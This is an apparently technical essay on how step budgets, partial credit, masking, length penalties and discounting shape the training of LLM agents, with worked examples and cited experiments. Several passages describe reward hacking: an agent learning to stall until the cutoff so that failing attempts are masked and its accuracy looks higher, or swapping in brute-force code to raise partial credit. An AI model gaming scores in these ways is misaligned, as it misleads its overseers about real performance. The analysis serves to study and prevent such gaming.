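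Strictly speaking, the guarantee that Ng and colleagues proved rules out partial credit. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in finite episodes, the potential must be zero in every final state. The trainer must therefore take back all the credit at the end. An agent that runs out of steps with two checks passing would lose its 2/5 at the cutoff, and its thrashing loss would be the same as under pass-or-fail scoring.

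Ma and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both deliberately let the agent keep the credit for its final state. In the *Tev* reward, a pass earns 1 and the final share of progress earns up to 0.25 more. No failed attempt can outscore a successful one, but an agent that passes fewer tasks can still have a higher average reward. Suppose one agent reworks code that already works, passes 55% of its tasks, and leaves nothing working when it fails. Its average reward is 0.55 × 1.25, or about 0.69. A second agent that never touches working code, passes only 50% of its tasks, and ends its failures almost complete averages about 0.75. Training would favour the second agent, even though the first finishes more tasks because it is willing to undo its work. Hu and colleagues calculate that this can happen only when the two success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

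### When partial credit softens the cutoff

The date program takes 30 useful steps. If one check passes after every six of them and the reward is the share of checks passed, an agent that wastes ten steps of a 35-step budget still has 25 useful ones, enough for four of the five checks. It loses 1/5, instead of the 1 it would lose under pass-or-fail scoring. Under a budget of 25, even a clean attempt can't finish the program, so the pass-or-fail loss is 0. With partial credit, the clean attempt passes four checks and the one with ten wasted steps passes two, so the loss is 2/5. Partial credit therefore lowers the loss when a clean attempt would finish just within the budget, and creates a loss when even a clean attempt would run out of steps.

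Whether partial credit raises or lowers the loss depends on the budget. Suppose progress accrues evenly over each attempt in the earlier exponential example, where the number of useful steps has a mean of 20. Partial credit then lowers the loss from ten wasted steps from 0.145 to 0.075 at a budget of 30, and from 0.032 to 0.009 at 60. At 200 it lowers the loss about tenfold, to 0.000003. At a budget of 15 the loss is about the same with partial credit as with pass-or-fail scoring, and at smaller budgets it is larger with partial credit.

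Partial credit does not reduce the loss if the trainer adds it to the reward for passing, as Hu and colleagues do. Under a budget of 35, a clean attempt at the date program then earns 1.25 and the thrashing attempt earns 0.2 for its four checks, a difference of 1.05.

Partial credit is most useful to a trainer when every attempt fails, because pass-or-fail scoring then produces no update. Hu and colleagues calculate that all eight attempts fail in 66% of groups when an agent has a 5% success rate, and in 92% when it has a 1% success rate. They also scored 24 groups of eight attempts at the retail database task. All 192 attempts got a terminal reward of 0, but in every group the attempts differed in their final progress. In one group, an agent built the complete database but never submitted it.

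These differences can make the update penalize thrashing. Suppose all eight attempts at the date program fail, but six pass four checks each and the other two, which thrashed, pass two each. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, it penalizes the two thrashing attempts as heavily as if the other six had passed outright, however small the weight on partial credit. Ma and colleagues found such differences in only 55% of all-fail groups for their smallest model and 39% for a larger one.

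Partial credit can add training signal without improving the final success rate. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models to write programs, using either pass-or-fail scoring or the share of tests passed as the reward. Partial credit provided plenty of extra signal, since 47% of its scores lay strictly between 0 and 1 in groups where scores differed. Yet the final success rate per attempt changed by between +0.3 and −2.2 percentage points. Li and colleagues argue that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A brute-force program may pass most tests but be unable to pass the rest, while a program that needs only a small fix may fail most of them.

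The models in that experiment wrote whole programs rather than editing them over many steps, but the problem probably carries over to agents. An agent could raise its partial credit by replacing a nearly correct program with a brute-force one, and lose credit by switching back. The final-state rule also makes any large revision risky near the deadline, because a program often fails most of its tests halfway through a sensible change.

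### What the agent can take back

With a few more steps, the agent that ended on two checks could have restored its earlier version and kept four. In a reversible environment, the agent can always do this within some fixed number of steps, B. If it makes a mistaken change in m steps, it wastes at most m + B steps by making the change and returning. In the notation used earlier, where F(n) is the probability that an attempt needs at most n useful steps and T is the budget, the loss under pass-or-fail scoring is at most

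F(T) − F(T − m − B).

This shrinks towards zero as the budget grows. With version control, B can be as low as one or two steps, however large the change, if the agent saved the earlier version and realises it was better. The bound covers one mistake, so an agent that makes the same mistake five times can waste five times as many steps.

Now suppose that each cycle of undoing and redoing has a probability d of destroying something that the task requires and the agent can't restore. An agent that goes through one cycle and wastes k steps then succeeds with probability (1 − d)F(T − k), and the loss is

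[F(T) − F(T − k)] + d × F(T − k).

The part in square brackets is the cutoff loss. The rest is the loss from destroyed work, which equals d times the success rate of an agent that wastes k steps without destroying anything. A larger budget slightly increases this second loss, because more attempts would have succeeded if the work hadn't been destroyed.

In the exponential example with ten wasted steps and an illustrative d = 2%, the cutoff loss is 0.032 at a budget of 60 steps, and destroyed work adds 0.018. At 200 steps, the cutoff loss is 0.00003, while the loss from destroyed work is 0.020, nearly 700 times as large. The two losses are equal at a budget of about 71 steps. With c cycles, the chance of losing something essential rises to 1 − (1 − d)^c, or about 10% for five cycles.

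Even a small risk of destroying work makes thrashing much easier to detect during training. With a budget of 200 steps and no such risk, the gap between clean and thrashing attempts reaches twice its standard error after about 550,000 attempts of each kind. With a 2% risk, it takes about 200. If the agent thrashes in a quarter of its attempts, that risk raises the share of groups of eight attempts containing a failure from 0.04% to about 4%. The signal is still weak, but the agent could learn from it over a long training run.

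The estimate assumes that the agent can't rebuild what it destroys. If it can rebuild the work in 40 steps, the accident only uses up more of the budget, which adds about 0.01 to the loss at a budget of 60 steps and 0.00001 at 200. The estimate also assumes that the score depends on the destroyed work. If the agent deletes a user's notes and no check covers them, it loses no reward, even if the user minds. Under partial credit, destroying the work behind one of five checks lowers the reward by only 1/5. Under credit for the best state, the agent loses nothing if it had already reached its peak.

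Wasted steps can also do permanent damage without a major deletion, because each one may introduce a fatal error that the agent never catches, as in the earlier example with a 1% chance per step. If that chance is e, an agent that wastes k steps loses a share 1 − (1 − e)^k of the successes it would otherwise have had, which is about ke when ke is small. If e is 0.2%, ten wasted steps lose it about 2% of its successes, as much as the 2% risk per cycle did. A generous budget can increase the loss here because it lets the agent waste more steps, and a hundred wasted steps would lose it about 18% of its successes.

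The agent's success rate puts a rough ceiling on e, the chance that a step causes a fatal error. If an agent succeeds at 90% of 100-step tasks and every step is equally risky, e is at most about 0.1%, even if fatal errors cause all the failures. Ten wasted steps would then lose the agent at most about 1% of its successes. For an agent that succeeds only half the time, e could be up to about 0.7%, and ten wasted steps would lose it up to about 7% of its successes. So this source of loss should shrink as agents become more reliable, unless wasted steps are riskier than ordinary ones. They might well be, since undoing work often means deleting or overwriting files, though restoring a saved version is less risky than reversing edits by hand.

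## Training experiments on episodes that run out of budget

The slack formula assumes that an attempt scores 0 if it runs out of steps, and that this 0 is used in training. Training methods for agents often break one of these assumptions. Many exclude timed-out attempts from the update, and others score whatever code the agent had written by the cutoff. The same ten wasted steps on the date program can therefore incur a full penalty under one method and no penalty under another.

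### Leaving timed-out attempts out of training

Masking became popular in training models to solve mathematics problems. Trainers set a maximum answer length and usually count a truncated answer as wrong. *DAPO* argues that this adds noise because it can penalize sound reasoning just for being long. It proposes overlong filtering, which masks the truncated answers. Adding the filter to plain GRPO raised a model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30% to 36%.

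*DeepSWE* (2025) extended the filter to a coding agent. Together AI and the research team Agentica trained the open model Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 real software tasks, with eight attempts at each. The agent could run commands, search the code, submit its work, and change files with an editor that had an undo command. It earned a reward of 1 if its code passed a selection of tests and 0 otherwise. The teams masked every attempt that reached the maximum context length, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute time limit, which they called compact filtering. During 200 training steps, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software issues, rose from 23% to 42%.

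Together AI gives two reasons for the filter. First, an agent may fix the problem in its first ten steps without realising it, then edit random files until the cutoff. If the tests still pass, the attempt earns 1, and the update reinforces the pointless edits along with the fix. Masking such attempts prevents this. It also means the agent can earn reward only by deliberately submitting, which should encourage it to test its work. Second, the filter is supposed to reduce overthinking within each step and spread the reasoning over more steps.

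The evidence for the first reason comes from a comparison on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, in which the filter prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. Together AI published this comparison only as a plot. For the second reason, Together AI shows that responses became shorter and attempts took more steps over the course of a run with the filter on. Without a matching run with the filter off, we can't tell whether the filter caused these changes.

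Rewarding attempts that contain loops can do harm. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) trained coding agents to imitate attempts that had passed every test. Some of these attempts contained long runs of nearly identical actions, mostly reading files piece by piece, and training on them severely degraded performance. The remedy was to drop any attempt with three identical actions or 20 file-reading commands in a row.

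Masking failed attempts has a different effect, because it removes a penalty instead of undeserved credit. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026), a method for training research agents, masks very long failures on the grounds that it is hard to tell where they went wrong. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks attempts that exceed the maximum number of rounds, because they made training unstable. But under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that thrashes past the deadline loses reward only through failures like these.

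### How much of the penalty survives

The effect of masking depends on whether the masked attempts still count towards the group average. In the earlier group of eight attempts at the date program, two thrash and run out of their 35 steps. If the trainer removes those two before averaging, the other six all have the same score, so the update leaves the library swaps as likely as before.

If the trainer masks the two attempts after averaging, the average is still 0.75 and the six clean attempts still get an advantage of +0.58. The thrashing attempts draw no penalty of their own, but making the clean choice more likely also makes the swaps less likely. When thrashing always leads to a timeout, the expected push against it shrinks from −q(1 − q)L to

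−q²(1 − q)L,

where q is the probability of thrashing and L is the thrashing loss. An agent that thrashes in a quarter of its attempts feels a quarter of the original push. If it thrashes in one attempt out of a hundred, only a hundredth remains, so masking does most to protect rare habits.

Together AI doesn't specify which version of compact filtering it used, and neither does the configuration guide for rLLM, the software behind the training run. The guide lists separate switches for masking attempts that exceed the turn limit, run out of time, grow too long or hit an error, and the whole filter is off by default. Compact filtering may therefore remove the cutoff penalty completely or only weaken it.

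He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, compared masking truncated answers before averaging, masking them after averaging, and not masking them. They trained a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters under a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer. This limit was tight, since about 40% of answers hit it at the start of their main run with it. Without a mask, the model learned to finish more often and its overall accuracy rose. With masking before averaging, the finished answers became more accurate, but more and more answers hit the limit and overall accuracy fell. Masking after averaging gave results in between.

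He and colleagues explain this by splitting overall accuracy into two factors:

overall accuracy = share of answers finished × accuracy of finished answers.

Masking before averaging trains only the second factor. A model can raise that factor by not finishing the answers it would probably get wrong. He and colleagues regard this as a form of reward hacking, meaning that the model improves its score without getting better at the task.

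An agent could do the same. Suppose it finishes every attempt and passes 60% of them. It then learns to stall until the cutoff, for example by swapping libraries back and forth, in most of the attempts that would have failed (30% of the total) and in a few that would have passed (10% of the total). It now finishes only 60% of its attempts. Its overall success rate has dropped from 60% to 50%, but its accuracy on finished attempts has risen from 60% to 83%. When an agent expects to fail, masking can therefore make thrashing until the cutoff more attractive than submitting.

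The masks also brought no benefit when He and colleagues tested the models with a limit of 32,000 tokens, which answers rarely reach. All three versions were equally accurate, and the unmasked one used fewer tokens. They left masks out of their final method. In its first stage, the average answer shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with comparable accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems. When they raised the limit in later stages, answers grew longer again and accuracy improved. The first stage is good evidence that scoring timeouts as 0 can remove a lot of waste when the budget is tight, although the model was writing single answers and He and colleagues measured length, not undone work.

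Whether to penalize truncated answers or filter them out of training may depend on slack. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which trained models on mathematics and code in stages, argues that the penalties add a lot of noise under tight limits. But in its last stage, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, training without the filter gave better results and more concise answers. One possible explanation is that a tight limit often cuts off sound answers, while most answers that reach a generous limit would not have succeeded even with more tokens.

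### Whether masking lets loops spread

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a coding agent, with ten attempts per task, and raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 20% to 39%. They object to masking overlong attempts because, in their experience, these often came from an agent stuck in a repetitive loop. Discarding them from training removes the negative examples, so the agent never learns to break out, and the loops can become more frequent.

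Golubev and colleagues don't report how often loops occurred or how a masked run compared with an unmasked one. Their mechanism is plausible but incomplete, because removing a penalty only stops training from making loops less frequent. Something else has to make them more frequent, possibly credit for loops in attempts that succeed anyway, or the incentive to stall.

*Part I* (2025), a study of common techniques for training reasoning models, comes closer to measuring the effect and suggests the opposite. During ordinary training, a growing share of the overlong answers consisted of repetition that the model could not stop, and this share was lower with masking. But masking also made answers longer under a limit of 20,000 tokens. If it pushes more sound but long answers past the limit, the share of loops among truncated answers can fall while the number of loops stays the same. The effect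 on coding agents remains an open question.

### Testing the code at the cutoff

Scoring every timeout as 0 also causes problems. *SWE-Master* (2026) at first trained coding agents this way, with limits on turns, tokens and time. Early in training, the agent sometimes cycled between writing tests and changing its code without ever submitting. About 20% of attempts ran out of budget and scored 0. The average reward declined and training eventually collapsed. By the slack formula, the cycling lost a great deal of reward, so training should have reduced it quickly.

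*SWE-Master* attributes this to the scoring, which gave no credit for partial progress and so failed to reinforce good reasoning. A later check found that 24.3% of the truncated attempts, or about 5% of all attempts, had already solved the problem and were lost only because the agent hadn't submitted. The agent either wasn't confident enough to stop checking or had written tests so strict that its own correct code couldn't pass them.

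The remedy was to submit the agent's current code automatically at the cutoff and multiply the reward by 0.5. *SWE-Master* masks an attempt only if the computing infrastructure fails. With these rules, reward and the number of turns per attempt both rose steadily during training, so the half reward did not make the agent use fewer turns overall. The agent also saw after each turn how many it had left, which makes it hard to tell how much the half reward contributed.

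Suppose an agent finishes the date program in 30 steps, then keeps swapping libraries until the cutoff at step 50, when the program happens to be working. If unsubmitted work scores 0, the thrashing loss is 1. If it earns the half reward, the loss is 0.5. If the trainer tests the code at the cutoff and gives full credit, as Together AI would have done without its filter, the loss is 0. But if the cutoff comes halfway through a swap, when the program doesn't run, the loss is 1 under all three rules.

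### Graded penalties

A trainer can also lower the reward gradually as an attempt approaches the limit. *DAPO* calls this soft overlong punishment. If H is the length at which the penalty starts, M is the maximum length and n is the length of the attempt, the trainer adds

- 0, if n is at most H
- (H − n)/(M − H), if n is between H and M
- −1, if n is more than M.

In *DAPO*, H is 16,384 tokens and M is 20,480, so the penalty applies only to the last fifth of the budget. Adding it to a setup that already used overlong filtering and one other change raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%.

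Golubev and colleagues use the same formula but count turns instead of tokens, and start the penalty much earlier. H is 10 turns, so the penalty applies to every turn after the tenth. M is 40 turns in the first stage of training and 80 in the second, so going ten turns past the threshold reduces the reward by 0.33 in the first stage and 0.14 in the second.

The date program takes 30 steps without thrashing and 40 with it. The table gives its thrashing loss when the trainer adds each rule to pass-or-fail scoring.

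| Rule | Budget 35 | Budget 45 | Budget 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed-out attempts masked | no score to compare | 0 | 0 |
| Timed-out attempts score 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty over the last fifth, as in *DAPO* | 1.71 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Penalty from step 10, as in Golubev and colleagues | 1.20 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

With a budget of 35 steps, the graded penalties give a loss above 1 because the thrashing attempt fails and also receives the maximum penalty of −1. The extra loss doesn't affect training in the group of eight, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. The graded penalties do affect training at 45 steps, where all eight attempts succeed and either penalty creates a difference in reward to learn from. At 50 steps, only the penalty that starts earlier still creates that difference.

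Masking failed attempts discourages thrashing the least of these choices, because it removes some or all of the cutoff loss and can reward stalling. It is best used for crashes that aren't the agent's fault and for lucky successes that the agent never submitted. Scoring timeouts as 0 keeps the cutoff loss and needs no tuning. It works best when timeouts are rare enough that most good attempts still earn reward, although thrashing then affects few scores.

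A graded penalty lowers the reward for thrashing even within the slack, but it shares the drawbacks of a fixed penalty per step. Under the budget of 50, the early penalty reduces the reward of the clean 30-step attempt from 1 to 0.5. In the first stage of training by Golubev and colleagues, a success that took all 40 turns earned 0, the same as a failure that ended within ten. An agent could therefore give up early on its slowest tasks without losing any reward. That doesn't seem to have become a major problem, since attempts grew longer in the second stage and more of them ended in a submission. But that stage also had a longer limit, a smaller penalty per turn and harder tasks, so the trend is weak evidence about the penalty's effect.

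### Penalizing repetition and starting over

Some recent training methods penalize signs of repetition instead of length. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent that answers questions by searching for text and images. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the training method subtracts 0.10 for each of several unwanted behaviors. Three penalties apply only to unsuccessful attempts: stopping after fewer than three tool calls, repeating stock phrases that indicate stalled reasoning, and using up the length limit of a single turn without calling a tool or answering correctly. The penalty for repeated or nearly identical searches applies even when the final answer is right.

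These penalties are small and capped. An agent that repeats a search twenty times loses the same 0.10 as one that repeats it just often enough to trigger the penalty. Because rewards cannot go below 0, an attempt whose answer scores 0 loses nothing by repeating itself. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which can magnify a difference of 0.10. Tai and colleagues omit this division to avoid amplifying slight inconsistencies in the scoring model's judgments, but this also weakens the penalty for repetition. They report no run without the penalties, so the effect of the penalties is unknown.

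The step budget in this experiment grew from 25 turns to 50 and then 75. The agent averaged 14.3 tool calls per attempt at the start and 21.7 at the end, so the typical number of unused turns rose from about 11 to 53. By the end, an average attempt could waste ten turns with little risk of running out. Tai and colleagues lengthened the budget gradually because a weak agent mostly wastes a large one. A run that allowed 75 turns from the start did no better early on than one with 25, and then got worse. But long searches sometimes succeed. In one training attempt, the agent used most of its 75 turns on fruitless and often very similar searches before it found the hotel it was looking for and answered correctly. It would have failed with a budget of 50 turns.

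In *LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026), a search agent can start over up to three times. Whenever an attempt reaches 32,768 tokens of the agent's own output without a final answer, the system deletes everything except the instructions and the question. The trainer leaves the deleted parts out of the update, which amounts to masking part of an attempt. This suits an agent that only looks things up. A coding agent would also need its files restored, or it would restart with half-finished changes and no record of making them.

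When Nong and colleagues tested the agent with resets switched off, it produced fewer extremely long responses than an agent trained without resets. This suggests that masking loops doesn't always make them more common. One likely reason is that a reset also denies credit to a long search that would eventually have succeeded, so most of the rewarded attempts are short. Accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points on one set of questions, rose by 1.9 on another and stayed the same on a third.

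The rest of the reward includes a penalty of 0.05 for each detected repetition, up to a total of 0.5. It also includes a bonus for tool calls in attempts with at least a partly correct answer, to encourage persistence. In a fully correct attempt with fewer than 20 calls, ten needless extra calls raise the reward by 0.045 if the system doesn't recognise them as repetition, so the thrashing loss is negative.

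Nong and colleagues also tried cutting the context limit from 128,000 tokens to 64,000. Many training attempts hit the lower limit, and the agent then wrote much shorter responses and used tools much less. Its reward fell to nearly zero. In testing, it gave a valid answer only 67% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the higher limit, and its accuracy on all three sets of questions fell by more than half. Training under the lower limit had discouraged searches that the agent needed.

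## Training experiments that put a price on steps or pay for progress

A step budget affects the reward only when the agent runs out of steps. In several experiments, trainers instead reduced the reward for every step, usually with a discount factor, or rewarded the agent for progress and took that reward back if it undid the work. Penalizing every step removed wasted steps from a simple guessing game, but on longer tasks it could also remove steps that the agent needed.

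### A game where shorter is better

*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection of training environments for language-model agents. In one of them, the agent guesses a hidden number between 1 and 50 and learns after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, always guessing the middle of the remaining range. Liu and colleagues put the optimum at log₂(50), or about 5.6 turns. (Counted exactly, a perfect binary search takes 4.9 guesses on average and at most six.) They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with different discount factors. With lower factors, the agent used fewer turns and its average approached the optimum.

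In this game, an agent thrashes when it guesses a number that earlier answers have ruled out, because the guess uses a turn and leaves the agent where it was. Such a guess can never help, so a penalty on turns discourages only bad play. If a win earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the first guess of a six-guess win is credited with 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and one wasted guess later on lowers this to 0.53.

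According to Liu and colleagues, developers who use GRPO get efficient behaviour by tuning the maximum number of turns instead. In the guessing game, a limit of six turns would work well. Binary search needs all six guesses for 19 of the 50 possible numbers, so an agent that wasted one guess would lose 38% of its games. With a limit of seven, it would lose none. A turn limit therefore has to be close to the number of turns the best strategy needs, which a developer rarely knows for a real task.

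Developers tune the limit because discounting is hard to combine with group comparisons. GRPO compares attempts that start from the same situation. After one guess, the attempts are in different situations, so comparing second guesses fairly would require several continuations from each. With eight continuations per turn, six turns would require 8⁶, or about 262,000, attempts. Most developers avoid this by treating the whole episode as one action with one score. Liu and colleagues point out that this effectively fixes the discount factor at 1 and removes the incentive to finish quickly. They instead calculate the discounted reward still to come at each turn and compare it with the average over all turns in a training batch.

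A trainer can still discount the final score before comparing the attempts, as in the earlier examples, but every turn in an attempt gets the same credit.

### A charge of half a percent per step

*IterResearch* gives each step its own reward, discounted by a factor of 0.995 for every step that remains before the end. Suppose the agent answers a question correctly in 5 steps in one attempt and in 20 in another. The third step is two steps from the end of the short attempt, so its reward is 0.995², or 0.990. In the long attempt it is 17 steps from the end, so its reward is 0.918. Each of the short attempt's five steps therefore gets 7.8% more reward than the same step in the long attempt.

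The trainer compares each step's credit with the average over all steps of all attempts at the question. If these were the only two attempts, the average would be 0.961. All five steps of the short attempt receive more than that, but so do the last eight steps of the long one, even if the agent wasted them. The discount mostly lowers the credit for steps that came before the waste. The wasted step receives only 0.5% less than a useful step would have at the same point.

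After training with the discount, the agent took an average of 18.04 turns per question, compared with 19.13 after the same training without it. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was about the same, at 49.1% with the discount and 48.3% without. The agent took 16.45 turns before reinforcement learning, so training lengthened its attempts either way and the discount only limited the increase. Turn counts alone don't show whether the discount removed repeated searches or useful turns.

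### Varying the price of exploration

Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, varied the discount factor from 0.5 to 1.0. They first taught their agents to undo a step. A teacher model saw a state and the one before it, and suggested an action that would lead back. If the action worked, it became a training example. In the main stage of training, the agent earned an extra reward for exploring, roughly

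max{value of current memory, γ² × value of memory with the new state added},

where γ is the discount factor and a second model estimates how much each memory helps the agent succeed. The factor is squared because exploring takes one step to see something new and at least one more to use it. At γ = 0.5, new information keeps only 25% of its estimated value, while at 0.9 it keeps 81%.

The table shows the average number of steps per attempt. AndroidWorld and OSWorld test agents that operate phones and desktop computers.

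| Discount factor | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 12.4 | 17.3 | 22.5 | 31.8 | 43.9 |
| WebShop | 10.1 | 15.4 | 19.8 | 27.6 | 38.7 |
| AndroidWorld | 13.2 | 19.8 | 22.7 | 30.9 | 44.8 |
| OSWorld | 11.8 | 18.3 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 42.6 |

Attempts were more than three times as long at 1.0 as at 0.5. The ALFWorld and WebShop rows are less trustworthy than the others because Hua and colleagues elsewhere report that their method averages 58.5 and 33.2 steps in those environments.

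Hua and colleagues found that a low discount factor discouraged the agent from gathering information it needed, while a very high one led it to collect redundant information that made its decisions worse, so they chose 0.9. In AndroidWorld, their method took more steps than GRPO (22.7 on average, compared with 16.9), but with the smallest model it succeeded in 76% of tasks, compared with 52% for GRPO. Training the agent to go back was one of several parts of the method that could have contributed to this gain, since success fell noticeably without it. In one example, an agent looking for a database of natural products opened the wrong page, went back, and used what it had seen to choose a better link.

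A smaller test found little effect from discounting. Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems with code in at most three turns, which leaves little room to undo and redo work. Average scores on two benchmarks were 45.4% at a discount factor of 0.5, 45.1% at 0.7, 46.9% at 0.9 and 46.2% at 1.0 (no discount). The small advantage of 0.9 over 1.0 is doubtful because the scores at 1.0 are identical to those of a run that also lacked partial credit for failed attempts, and adding only the discount to that run lowered the average to 45.3%.

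### Paying for each check the agent passes

ProCredit, Ma and colleagues' method, does not penalize steps. After every turn, the trainer gives a reward equal to 0.5 times the change in the share of checks that pass. A turn spent only looking something up therefore gets no reward, and redoing undone work restores exactly the reward lost by undoing it.

For example, suppose a user wants the wake-up alarm set to 06:00 and two other alarms, Gym and Work, switched off. There are three checks, so each is worth 0.167. In the first attempt, the agent reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete. In the second, it changes the wake-up time and switches off Gym but forgets Work. In the third, it does everything. The first two attempts would score 0 under an outcome reward. With progress rewards, the three attempts score 0, 0.333 and 1.5.

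The trainer then calculates two advantages and adds them. One compares the total scores of the attempts, as GRPO does, which gives −0.78, −0.35 and +1.13. The other gives each turn the total reward from that turn onward, minus the average of this total over every turn in the group. A turn's credit therefore exceeds the next turn's by the amount of progress it made. If the agent switched Gym back on, that turn would get 0.167 less credit than the next one.

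Ma and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, a simulated world of apps in which agents carry out tasks for a user. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on 90 tasks, with eight attempts per task and at most 50 turns per attempt. The table shows the percentage of 168 test tasks that the agents completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
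|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with an outcome reward | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| GRPO with final progress added to the score | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| ProCredit with a discount factor of 0.95 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |

Without a discount, ProCredit also beat GRPO on a harder set of 417 tasks, by 6.5, 3.1 and 1.4 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest. The advantage probably shrank because larger models fail less often, which leaves less missing information for partial credit to supply. On the first set of tasks, another method that used only outcome rewards came within 0.2 points of ProCredit at the largest model size.

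Adding final progress to GRPO's episode score did not reliably help. This version of GRPO gives each attempt the same total score as ProCredit, so an agent with the same behaviour has the same thrashing loss under both. They differ in how the trainer distributes credit among the turns. Both can learn from groups in which every attempt fails, so this ability probably doesn't explain ProCredit's gains by itself.

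Rewarding progress did not make the agents faster either. Without a discount, attempts by agents trained with ProCredit were about as long as those by agents trained with GRPO. The middle-sized model averaged 31 turns even on hard tasks, which left 19 to spare, so an average attempt could waste ten more turns without losing reward. Success rates and attempt lengths also don't show whether the agents undid their own work less often.

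### What a charge of 5% per turn removed

With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 1, the two smaller models' attempts were 9% and 20% shorter than GRPO's. The success rates of the three models fell by about 3, 10 and 13.5 percentage points.

Ma and colleagues call the cause a length tax. If the agent adds a turn that changes nothing, each earlier turn loses 5% of the discounted value of the rewards that come after the added turn. The loss is the same whether the agent used that turn to reread a file pointlessly or to look up something essential. In groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt got the highest average credit more than 90% of the time. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts without a discount, the shortest attempt came first in only 5% to 16% of groups.

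For the middle-sized model, the results by difficulty were as follows.

| Tasks | Turns, no discount | Turns, 0.95 | Success, no discount | Success, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

On hard tasks, the agent saved seven turns but lost half of its successes. If those turns had all been thrashing, removing them should not have lowered the success rate. Some of the loss may come from a mismatch within the update, because ProCredit discounts the credit for individual turns but not the comparison between whole attempts, so the two parts optimize different objectives. Results also varied more between training runs with the discount. But GiGPO, which compares turns taken from the same state, showed a similar pattern. Removing its discount raised success from 57.0% to 74.4% with the largest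 model and from 69.8% to 75.3% with the middle one, though it made almost no difference with the smallest.

To avoid this problem, Ma and colleagues also tried applying the discount only when all eight attempts succeeded, since the longer attempts then appear to contain unnecessary turns. This did no harm at the smallest size but lowered success by about 4 points at each of the other two. The agent may have learned to skip checks that found nothing on easy tasks but would have caught mistakes on harder ones.

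The different result in *IterResearch* may be mostly due to the size of the discount. A reward 20 turns away keeps 90% of its value at a discount factor of 0.995 per turn, but only 36% at 0.95. The smaller discount did no measurable harm, but it removed only about one turn in eighteen.

### Waste and exploration at the same price

Suppose the agent writing the date program can spend ten steps testing all three libraries on sample files before it chooses one. This raises its chance of success from p to p′. Under a discount factor γ, testing increases the expected reward only if

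γ¹⁰ × p′ > p.

If the agent would succeed half the time without the tests, a factor of 0.95 makes them worthwhile only if they raise its chance of success above 84%. At 0.995, they only have to raise it above 53%. But the higher factor also greatly reduces the penalty for swapping libraries back and forth. If a trainer lowers the factor to penalize this thrashing more, exploration has to improve the agent's chance of success by more to be worthwhile.

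Exempting an agent's first steps from a penalty can protect some exploration. *RetroAgent* (2026) describes an agent that plans ways to synthesise chemicals, with a penalty that applies only to successful attempts. The first 20 calls to a prediction model carry no penalty, and each further call lowers the reward by 0.02, up to a total penalty of 0.3. An agent that needs 10 calls can waste another 10 without losing any reward. One that needs 20 loses 0.2 for the same waste, and one that needs 35 has already reached the maximum, so it loses nothing more. At any given call count, a useful call and a useless one lower the reward by the same amount.

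### Charging for repetition

Other experiments penalize only steps that bring the agent nothing new. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) subtracted 1/40 of the reward for success whenever the environment's response exactly matched an earlier one in the same episode. An agent that takes ten such steps therefore loses a quarter of the reward for success.

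One experiment compared two agents trained from the same small model in ALFWorld, with identical settings except for a penalty on wasted steps. After 100 training steps, both were tested on 128 episodes in unfamiliar rooms. The penalty reduced the share of repeated responses from 62% to 37%. The penalized agent visited an average of 6.9 distinct places instead of 4.9, found the target object in 86% of episodes instead of 65%, and completed more tasks. In this experiment, the penalty increased exploration, whereas discounting tends to reduce it.

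Dupty and colleagues also compared their fully trained agent with one trained by GiGPO. In ALFWorld, their agent averaged 22 steps per episode and the GiGPO agent averaged 32. In WebShop, where episodes lasted only five or six steps, the two agents had nearly the same episode length and repetition. This comparison is weaker evidence about the penalty because the training algorithms also differed.

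The penalty comes close to penalizing thrashing, but in some cycles it falls on the wrong step. Suppose an agent moves a cup from a table to a shelf, puts it back, and then moves it to the shelf again. Undoing the first move produces a new response, so it brings no penalty. Redoing the move can repeat an earlier response and incur the penalty. Many useful reversals would therefore go unpenalized. But a coding agent that undoes a bad change and reruns its tests would be penalized for getting the same result as before, even though that result confirms that the repair worked. Exact matching can also miss repetition when the wording varies, as it often does outside ALFWorld.

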